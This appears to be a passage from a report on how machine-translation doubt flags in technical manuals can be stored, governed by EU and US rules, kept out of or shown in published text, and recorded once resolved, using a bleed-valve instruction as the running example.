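An English-speaking engineer may have to approve a German manual that they cannot read. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested which feedback helps people judge a translation they cannot read well. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Each person judged 20 sentences, half of which needed a bilingual reviewer. They judged each sentence first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback.

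| Feedback | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Highlighting was the only feedback that brought no significant improvement, presumably because the highlighted words were in Spanish. The written assessment changed more decisions from right to wrong than any other feedback, yet people found it as helpful as the back-translation and the table. Evidently, a fluent explanation can persuade people who cannot check it.

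To make the table, software generated questions from the English sentence and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the Spanish translated back into English. For the bleed valve, one row might look like this:

| Question | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Below what pressure may the technician open the valve? | 0.5 bar | 5 bar |

An engineer can see that mismatch without knowing German. But a back-translation can also repair an error, as in Oksanen's Estonian example, and the table would then show matching answers. Ki and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which back-translation increased people's confidence without improving their decisions. In their own study, participants were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones. An engineer with such a table could catch some errors, but should not replace a reviewer who reads both languages.

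People who can read only the translation are worse off. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations and asked them to choose the picture that matched each message. One translation read "Write letters" instead of "I stepped on letters". The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not detect any of the types of error, not even clumsy English that other English speakers had noticed in a separate check. They often relied on a translation because they had no strategy for judging it, not because they assumed it was right. The study did not test flags, but a technician who reads only German would be in the same position.

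*Measuring User’s Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) had people select the machine-translated sentences that needed a professional translator and rewarded them for not selecting too many. They became somewhat better at predicting errors with practice, especially if they knew some of the source language. But they relied mainly on visible signs of trouble in the text, which are absent when a fluent translation gives the wrong pressure limit.

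### How flags travel with the text

A manual passes through several programs before publication, and a flag that exists only on one program's screen disappears when someone exports the file. Publishers therefore need to store flags as data. Three standards can hold parts of a flag, but none has dedicated fields for everything in the bleed-valve example.

XLIFF is a file format for exchanging source and target segments between translation programs. In version 2, each segment can have a state of initial, translated, reviewed or final. A translation proposal can have a quality score. A note can apply to the source or the target text and have a priority from 1 to 10. The readings and the question would fit in such a note, but only as free text, which another program cannot interpret.

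ITS 2.0, the W3C's Internationalization Tag Set, is a set of labels for XML and HTML documents, and XLIFF 2.1 includes a module for it. The labels can record a machine translation system's name and confidence score, from 0 to 1. They can also mark a quality issue with a type, a comment and a severity from 0 to 100, and name the people, organisations and tools that translated or revised a passage. The issue types include terminology, omission and numbers, but not ambiguity in the original, which would have to be labelled "other". The confidence field accepts whatever score a system produces, so 0.9 from one system may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

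S1000D is a specification for technical publications, used mainly in aerospace and defence. It divides a manual into data modules, such as one maintenance procedure, and records whether each module is unverified or has passed a first or second verification. It can also record whether people checked the procedure at a desk, on the equipment, or both. It has no standard field for an AI model's confidence in a sentence.

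| Part of the flag | XLIFF 2.1 without the ITS module | ITS 2.0 | S1000D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Score for a translation proposal | 0 to 1, with the system's name | No standard field |
| Type of doubt | Free-text note | Issue type, with none for ambiguity | No standard field |
| Severity | Priority of a note | 0 to 100 | No standard field for a sentence |
| Verification | State of a segment | Who revised the passage | Status of a whole module |

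A publisher can combine these standards by giving each flag an identifying number, keeping the full record in a separate database, and putting only the number and a short note in the files. After each conversion, software should check that every open flag is still present, because some programs discard notes they do not recognise. It should also prevent a segment from being marked as final, or an S1000D module as verified, while it contains an open flag.

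Translation memories need the same check. If a translator stores the German bleed-valve sentence while the engineer's answer is pending, the next manual with the same English sentence will receive it as an exact match, with no sign that anyone doubted it. The software should keep flagged segments out of the shared memory until someone has resolved the flags. If an author later changes the English wording, the software should reopen the flag, because the engineer's answer applied to the old sentence.

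## Legal duties, and who should see an unresolved flag

Publishers mostly decide for themselves whether to keep sentences with open flags out of a published manual, because few laws mention doubtful wording. Laws on instructions usually specify the languages, require text that users can understand, and make a company responsible for it, but they mostly let the company decide how to check a translation. Two exceptions are a US health-care rule that requires a person to review certain machine translations, and European aviation rules that require maintenance companies to record ambiguous instructions.

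### Machinery in the European Union

Until 20 January 2027, when the rules change, machinery manufacturers must follow the European Union's Machinery Directive. Under its 2019 text, they must print "Original instructions" on every language version they have verified. Any other version must be marked "Translation of the original instructions" and come with the original. The translation can come from the manufacturer, its representative or whoever brings the machine into the language area.

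These words flag the whole manual without showing which sentences are doubtful. But a technician who suspects a mistake knows that an original exists and can look the sentence up there, if they can read its language.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that this year's changes to EU law on AI did not move that date. The Regulation requires instructions to be "clear, understandable and legible" and in a language that users can easily understand, as determined by each member state. It does not require manufacturers to mark instructions as originals or translations, or to supply the original with a translation. *EU Machinery Regulation 2027*, a guide from the translation company tolingo, concludes that all language versions now have the same formal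 status, which raises the standard for each of them. As a seller of translations, tolingo has an interest in this conclusion, but its reading fits the legal text.

Neither law requires human review of a translation or a record of doubts about it. A manufacturer could legally publish an unchecked machine translation if it happened to be clear and correct. If the translation turned out to be wrong, the manufacturer might have to correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and member states can set criminal penalties for serious infringements.

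The Regulation also allows digital instructions. *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (Heuer-James and Schmeling, 2023) describes this as the most important change for people who write instructions. The manufacturer must keep digital instructions online for the machine's expected lifetime, and for at least 10 years. It can correct them as soon as an engineer answers a question, without waiting for the next print run. But users must also be able to print and save them, so a printed copy in a workshop may still contain an error long after the manufacturer has corrected it online.

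### Medical devices

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to supply labels and instructions in the official languages chosen by each country where the device is available. Switzerland has a similar rule, which led to the Defibtech recall. The EU Regulation also requires the manufacturer to have a qualified person responsible for ensuring that someone checks the device's conformity before release. That check should include the instructions, but the Regulation doesn't require anyone to compare each translation sentence by sentence with the original.

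Importers and distributors can translate the information themselves without taking on all of a manufacturer's obligations. They must then state on the device, its packaging or an accompanying document that they did so, and give their name and address. A nurse who finds a strange sentence then at least knows whom to ask. The same article requires them to have a quality management system with procedures that keep the translation accurate and up to date. Those procedures should also include a way to ask the manufacturer about ambiguous wording in the original.

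### Aircraft maintenance

The aviation rule comes closest to requiring a record of doubt. Under the EU's Part-145 rules, an aircraft maintenance company must have a procedure for recording any inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous instruction that its staff find in maintenance data, and for notifying the author. If a mechanic noticed the two readings of the bleed-valve instruction, the company would have to notify the manufacturer.

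But the procedure starts only when a reader notices a problem, so it doesn't replace a search for second readings before publication.

Part-145 companies must also copy maintenance data accurately onto their work cards, or refer to it precisely. Licensed staff who release an aircraft must be able to read the language of the documentation. In the United States, mechanics must follow the manufacturer's current manual or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration. None of these rules specifically requires a second person to check a machine-translated work card, but a company that translates its cards remains responsible for their accuracy.

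### Human review in US health care

The US rule is section 92.201 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. It applies to hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding, when they communicate with people who know little English. If such an organisation uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these cases:

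- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

All three conditions concern the text, so they apply even when a model is 99.9% confident. The mandatory reading list for dangerous passages follows the same principle, but the US rule applies it to whole documents. A hospital that machine-translates instructions for home oxygen equipment would need a translator to review them, while a manufacturer's own manual would normally fall outside the rule.

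The US health department proposed the requirement in 2022. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that, according to the department, every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use. Those studies tested older systems, so the evidence for the rule is now weaker, but fluent errors in a dosage or a warning are still dangerous even if they are rarer.

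The rule also covers language models, at least when they translate. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes the department's definition of machine translation, which includes any automated, text-based tool that translates instantly between languages. Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services*, a legal commentary, notes that the regulations don't prohibit such tools but do require the human review. It is less clear how the rule applies when a model drafts Spanish instructions directly, because the translator has no English original to compare them with. The rule does not require a record of what the translator doubted or changed.

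### Whether the EU AI Act applies

A tool that translates or drafts manuals is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, the category with the Act's strictest ordinary requirements. That category covers a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Neither use of the tool is on the list, and the tool is not part of the product the manual describes.

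EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, gives examples of AI that affects a machine's safety, such as a vision system that detects people. Since July 2026, the technical requirements for such systems no longer come directly from the AI Act, and the European Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. For other high-risk systems, the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

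An assistant built into a machine's control panel would be harder to classify. If it only displays a translated manual, it is still mainly a reading aid, but a regulator could reasonably consider it a safety function to tell the technician when it is safe to open the bleed valve.

The Act separately requires providers of generative AI to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. It exempts tools that don't substantially change the meaning of what the user supplied, which might cover faithful translation. The mark shows that a machine produced the text, but not which sentences are doubtful.

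### Standards for instructions and translation

Several standards specify how to check a translation, but companies don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. IEC/IEEE 82079-1 (2019) is the general international standard for instructions for use. It covers how companies plan, write, review, test and translate instructions, and the skills of the people who do this work.

ISO 17100 (2015) applies to human translation and requires a second person to compare the whole translation with the original. Machine translation followed by post-editing falls under a separate standard, ISO 18587 (2017), which requires a qualified post-editor to correct the output until it is comparable to a human translation. A company that publishes unflagged segments without having anyone read them, as some developers intend, could not claim to follow ISO 18587 for those segments.

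These three standards call for human review, but none requires a record of each doubtful passage and how it was resolved. A reviewer can read every sentence, ask the engineer about five of them, and leave no record of the answers in the finished manual.

The American standards organisation ASTM takes a different approach and labels the finished translation. Its standard F2575, *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2023), is meant for all translation projects, whoever does the work. The 2023 edition had the labels "Bilingually Reviewed Translation" and "Unedited Machine Translation". In October 2024, *Revision of F2575-23e2 Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2024) proposed one change, replacing those labels with "Professionally Verified Translation" and "Un-Verified Translation". A new edition, *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025), followed in November 2025,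 presumably with the new labels.

The new wording, "un-verified", is better for safety because it means that no qualified person has checked the text. A company could avoid the earlier wording, "unedited machine translation", by having an unqualified employee change a few words. Like the old markings on machinery manuals, though, the new label applies to the whole text, so a technician who sees it on a 400-page manual still doesn't know which sentence to question.

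| Rule or standard | Human review of a translation | Record of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Not required | Not required |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Only a general conformity check before release | Not required |
| EU aviation rules (Part-145) | Not specifically required | Required for faults that staff find |
| US health-care rule | Required for critical, exacting or technical text | Not required |
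| EU AI Act | Probably not required for manuals | Probably not required for manuals |
| IEC/IEEE 82079-1 | Part of preparing instructions | Not for each passage |
| ISO 17100 | Required, by a second person | Not for each passage |
| ISO 18587 | Required, by a post-editor | Not for each passage |
| ASTM F2575 | Shown by a label | One label for the whole text |

### The white paper on AI and Simplified Technical English

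STEMG, the group that maintains Simplified Technical English, has gone further than the older standards in addressing AI. In its June 2026 white paper, it recommends that companies write internal policies for handling data, validating models and assuring quality, and that they give writers examples of safe and unsafe practices. It also suggests in-house AI tools where confidentiality is critical. If an AI tool's output conflicts with the standard, the standard takes priority. STEMG does not endorse any AI product.

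The white paper is a short position statement with no test results. It calls for AI-assisted work that others can audit, but doesn't explain how to record a doubt or its resolution. It recommends developing benchmarks for AI writing in Simplified Technical English, which could eventually help companies choose a model.

In their white paper, STEMG advise companies to use disclaimers that indicate where AI helped with the content, and with what scope and limitations, but they don't specify who should read them. Inside the company, a reviewer can use a disclaimer to see which chapters a model drafted and which checks those chapters have not passed. In the published manual, the sentence "AI helped to prepare this chapter and it may contain errors" would leave the technician with the same problem as an unresolved flag.

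### Why published manuals should not contain flags

Suppose the bleed-valve instruction went to print with a note that its conditions could group in two ways. The argument against such notes has three premises:

1. The reader cannot settle the doubt.
2. The manufacturer can settle it, and is responsible for doing so.
3. A warning about the wording shifts the risk to the reader without reducing it.

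If all three are true, the publisher should settle every flag before release or withhold the passage.

Most readers have no design data, and often no original text. A technician cannot tell by looking at the valve whether an installed lock pin makes it safe to open at 6 bar. Some doubts are easier to settle at the machine than at a desk. If the machine has only one pin, a technician can probably work out which part *Splint* refers to. But the manufacturer cannot know how much each reader will work out, especially over a machine's lifetime of 20 years or more.

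EU law makes the manufacturer responsible. Its general framework for product rules, quoted in tcworld, a magazine for technical writers, requires companies to ensure that the information they provide is accurate and complete. Official guidelines on protective equipment, quoted in the European Safety Federation's *Good practice for digital instructions for use by manufacturer* (2024), give the manufacturer "sole and ultimate responsibility" for its product's conformity. The manufacturer or its representative must also provide the translation.

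It is less certain that the manufacturer can settle the doubt. The engineer who designed an old machine may have retired, and the test reports may be missing. In that case someone has to repeat the test or write a procedure that doesn't depend on the answer. This may be expensive, but the manufacturer only has to do it once. If the manufacturer prints the doubtful sentence and 1,000 technicians each spend an hour trying to find out what it means, their customers lose 1,000 hours, and some of the technicians will guess.

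The printed note would also shift blame to a technician who chose the wrong reading, because the manufacturer could say that the manual had warned them. A court might not accept that defence. From January 2027, machinery instructions must be clear and understandable, and printing a note that a sentence has two possible meanings comes close to admitting that the sentence does not comply.

The Machinery Regulation itself provides the strongest counterexample, because it requires manufacturers to print the uncertainty of their noise and vibration measurements and to warn users about risks that remain despite the machine's safety features. Readers can use this information. For example, an employer who knows that a noise level is 84 decibels, give or take 3, can buy hearing protection for 87. The manufacturer also cannot remove measurement uncertainty by writing more carefully. By contrast, the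 engineer can resolve the doubt about how the bleed-valve conditions group by answering one question, and the technician has no similar way to allow for that doubt.

The manufacturer cannot always withhold a doubtful passage, because the Regulation requires instructions for maintenance and for what to do after an accident or breakdown. If the passage describes the only safe way to release trapped pressure, the manual is incomplete without it. The manufacturer should then hold back the machine until the doubt is resolved, and so has a strong reason to ask about it early.

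A manufacturer may find a reason to doubt a procedure after thousands of people have the manual. It should then give them an instruction they can follow, such as "Do not open the bleed valve until you receive the revised procedure". This prevents the dangerous action without requiring the technician to interpret anything. The premises therefore support a fairly strict rule for published manuals, as long as the publisher has the authority and the time to delay publication.

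### Translating a foreign manual at the machine

A technician working on a second-hand press may have only a manual in a language they can't read, and translate it with a phone. Nobody reviews the translation before the technician starts work. The Berlin hospital staff were in a similar position when they translated the label on the knee implants themselves.

The Machinery Regulation allows maintenance instructions for specialised staff appointed by the manufacturer to be in a single EU language that those staff understand. If the owner later sends someone else, that person may not understand the language. Mechanics abroad who work from English aircraft manuals, and technicians who get answers about a manual from an AI system, can face a similar problem.

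The case against showing flags mostly fails here. No publisher is available to resolve the doubt, so hiding the flag does not pass it to someone better able to judge. The technician already bears the risk, and hiding the flag would only leave them knowing less about it. Like the museum visitors who knew no Spanish, the technician would probably not notice an error without help.

A flag for this reader needs different content from one for a reviewer. A confidence score would be useless, and so would a note about the scope of "or". The screen should show what the technician may do now, followed by the question to ask:

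> This instruction has two possible meanings. Do not open the bleed valve. Ask the manufacturer: "May I open it at 0.5 bar or more if the lock pin is installed?"

It should also show the original sentence beside the translation. Even someone who can't read the original can check that 0.5 bar has not become 5 bar, or match a part number with the plate on the machine.

There is a good case for stopping work as well as showing the flag. In the earlier cost example, an error in the bleed-valve instruction would cost 100,000 euros on average. Suppose that stopping the machine for an hour to ask someone costs 500 euros. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above

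500 / 100,000 = 0.5%

This threshold is far higher than the publisher's one in 50,000, because asking at the machine costs much more than a review. The technician can't reasonably stop for every possible doubt. But if a flag means a 10% chance of error, carrying on has an expected cost of 10,000 euros, 20 times the cost of asking.

Whether a technician can rely on an unflagged sentence depends on whether anyone has tested the tool. To support an error rate below 0.5% at 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 600 similar unflagged sentences and find no errors. Hardly anyone will have done this for a phone app used with the manual of an old press. Without such a test, the technician should ask about every step that could kill or permanently injure someone, whether or not the app flags it. For less serious steps, such as choosing a cleaning cloth, they can carry on, taking extra care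 if the app shows a flag.

A strict stopping rule causes problems besides lost production. If an app tells technicians to stop at every second step, they may switch to one that shows no flags. At night or at sea, there may be nobody to call. Sometimes waiting is dangerous, for instance when pressure is rising or a colleague is trapped.

The US health-care rule has a useful model for such emergencies, although it concerns spoken interpreting for patients. A hospital normally cannot rely on an unqualified adult to interpret, but according to the eCFR, it may do so temporarily if there is an imminent threat to safety and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The qualified interpreter must confirm or supplement the conversation once they arrive. Similarly, a technician could act on an unreviewed translation when waiting is more dangerous, and have someone check it as soon as possible.

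The comparison is limited because an interpreter can correct a misunderstood answer ten minutes later, whereas an opened valve releases its pressure before anyone can close it. The emergency exception should therefore favour actions that make the machine safer and are easy to reverse, such as switching off the power or moving people away. If the only remaining option is to open the valve, someone who understands the machine should decide, even if they can't read the manual either.

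The technician may need to ask a bilingual colleague or someone who knows the design, depending on the question, and the employer should arrange this contact before the job. EU rules on work equipment require employers to give workers instructions they can understand, so relying on a phone at the machine is a poor way to meet that duty. A reviewed translation of the 20 or 30 most dangerous steps would cost little and also help the next technician.

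### A record of who settled each flag

When someone settles a flag, the publisher should record who decided, what they decided and on what evidence. Suppose the engineer answers that nobody may open the bleed valve at 0.5 bar or more, even with the pin installed. With invented details, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt and severity | Ambiguity in the original; death or permanent injury |
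| Text at the time | English sentence from version 4 of the manual |
| Question | May a technician open the valve at 0.5 bar or more if the lock pin is installed? |
| Answer | No. The pin only stops the fan from turning. |
| Decided by | Design engineer responsible for the valve, with date |
| Evidence | Valve drawing, version 6; pressure test report 112 |
| Change | English rewritten as a vertical list; all translations revised |
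| Checked by | A second engineer, and one reviewer for each language |
| Reopen if | The valve, the pin or the English sentence changes |

The evidence field is the most important. An entry such as "checked, OK" shows only that someone closed the flag. For an ambiguous sentence, the evidence should include the author's answer and a document that supports it. For a doubtful term, a parts list with the approved name may be enough. If the model's low confidence was the only reason for doubt, a qualified reviewer's comparison of the two texts is reasonable evidence. Agreement from a second model is weak evidence in all three cases, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

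Dismissed flags need an entry too. A reviewer may be right that *Sperrstift* is a harmless synonym, but without a recorded reason, nobody can later distinguish that decision from a careless one. For low-severity flags, a reason chosen from a short list is enough. The software can fill in the text, version and date. If the remaining work takes a minute for each of 185 flags, keeping the record adds about three hours to reviewing a manual in one language. Later translations should need fewer entries, because questions about the original will already have answers.

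For the most severe class, a second person who neither wrote the passage nor trained people to follow it should approve the decision. At Épinal, a question about the radiotherapy settings would have gone to the physicist whose demonstration was apparently wrong. The person who releases the manual should then see a list of any flags still open.

Manufacturers can keep the history of doubtful sentences in the product's technical file, where HSENI, the workplace safety regulator in Northern Ireland, already advises them to put the original manual and its translations. The Machinery Regulation requires them to keep a machine's technical documentation for at least 10 years. Neither the advice nor the regulation covers this history, but storing it with the translations would let an inspector or a later editor find out why the wording changed.

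A company's lawyers may reasonably object that such a record would help an injured person to sue. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a product can be defective because of its instructions, and courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence. A record showing that someone closed a severe flag without evidence would be very damaging. But if the company asked the engineer, kept the answer and corrected the text, the record would be proof of its care. Without a record, the company would have to rely on what people remembered years later.

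Having to record every flag could also lead a company to produce fewer of them. The publisher should therefore record the model version, the threshold and the segments that nobody read. If flags fall from 185 to 40 after someone raises the threshold, an auditor can then see that the text may not have improved.

If someone is injured, these details help investigators find the step that failed. If the model missed the error, that is a reason to test and retrain it. If the reviewer dismissed a correct flag, they may have had too many false alarms or too little time. If the engineer gave a wrong answer, a better detector would not have helped, and the manufacturer has to find every other instruction based on that answer.
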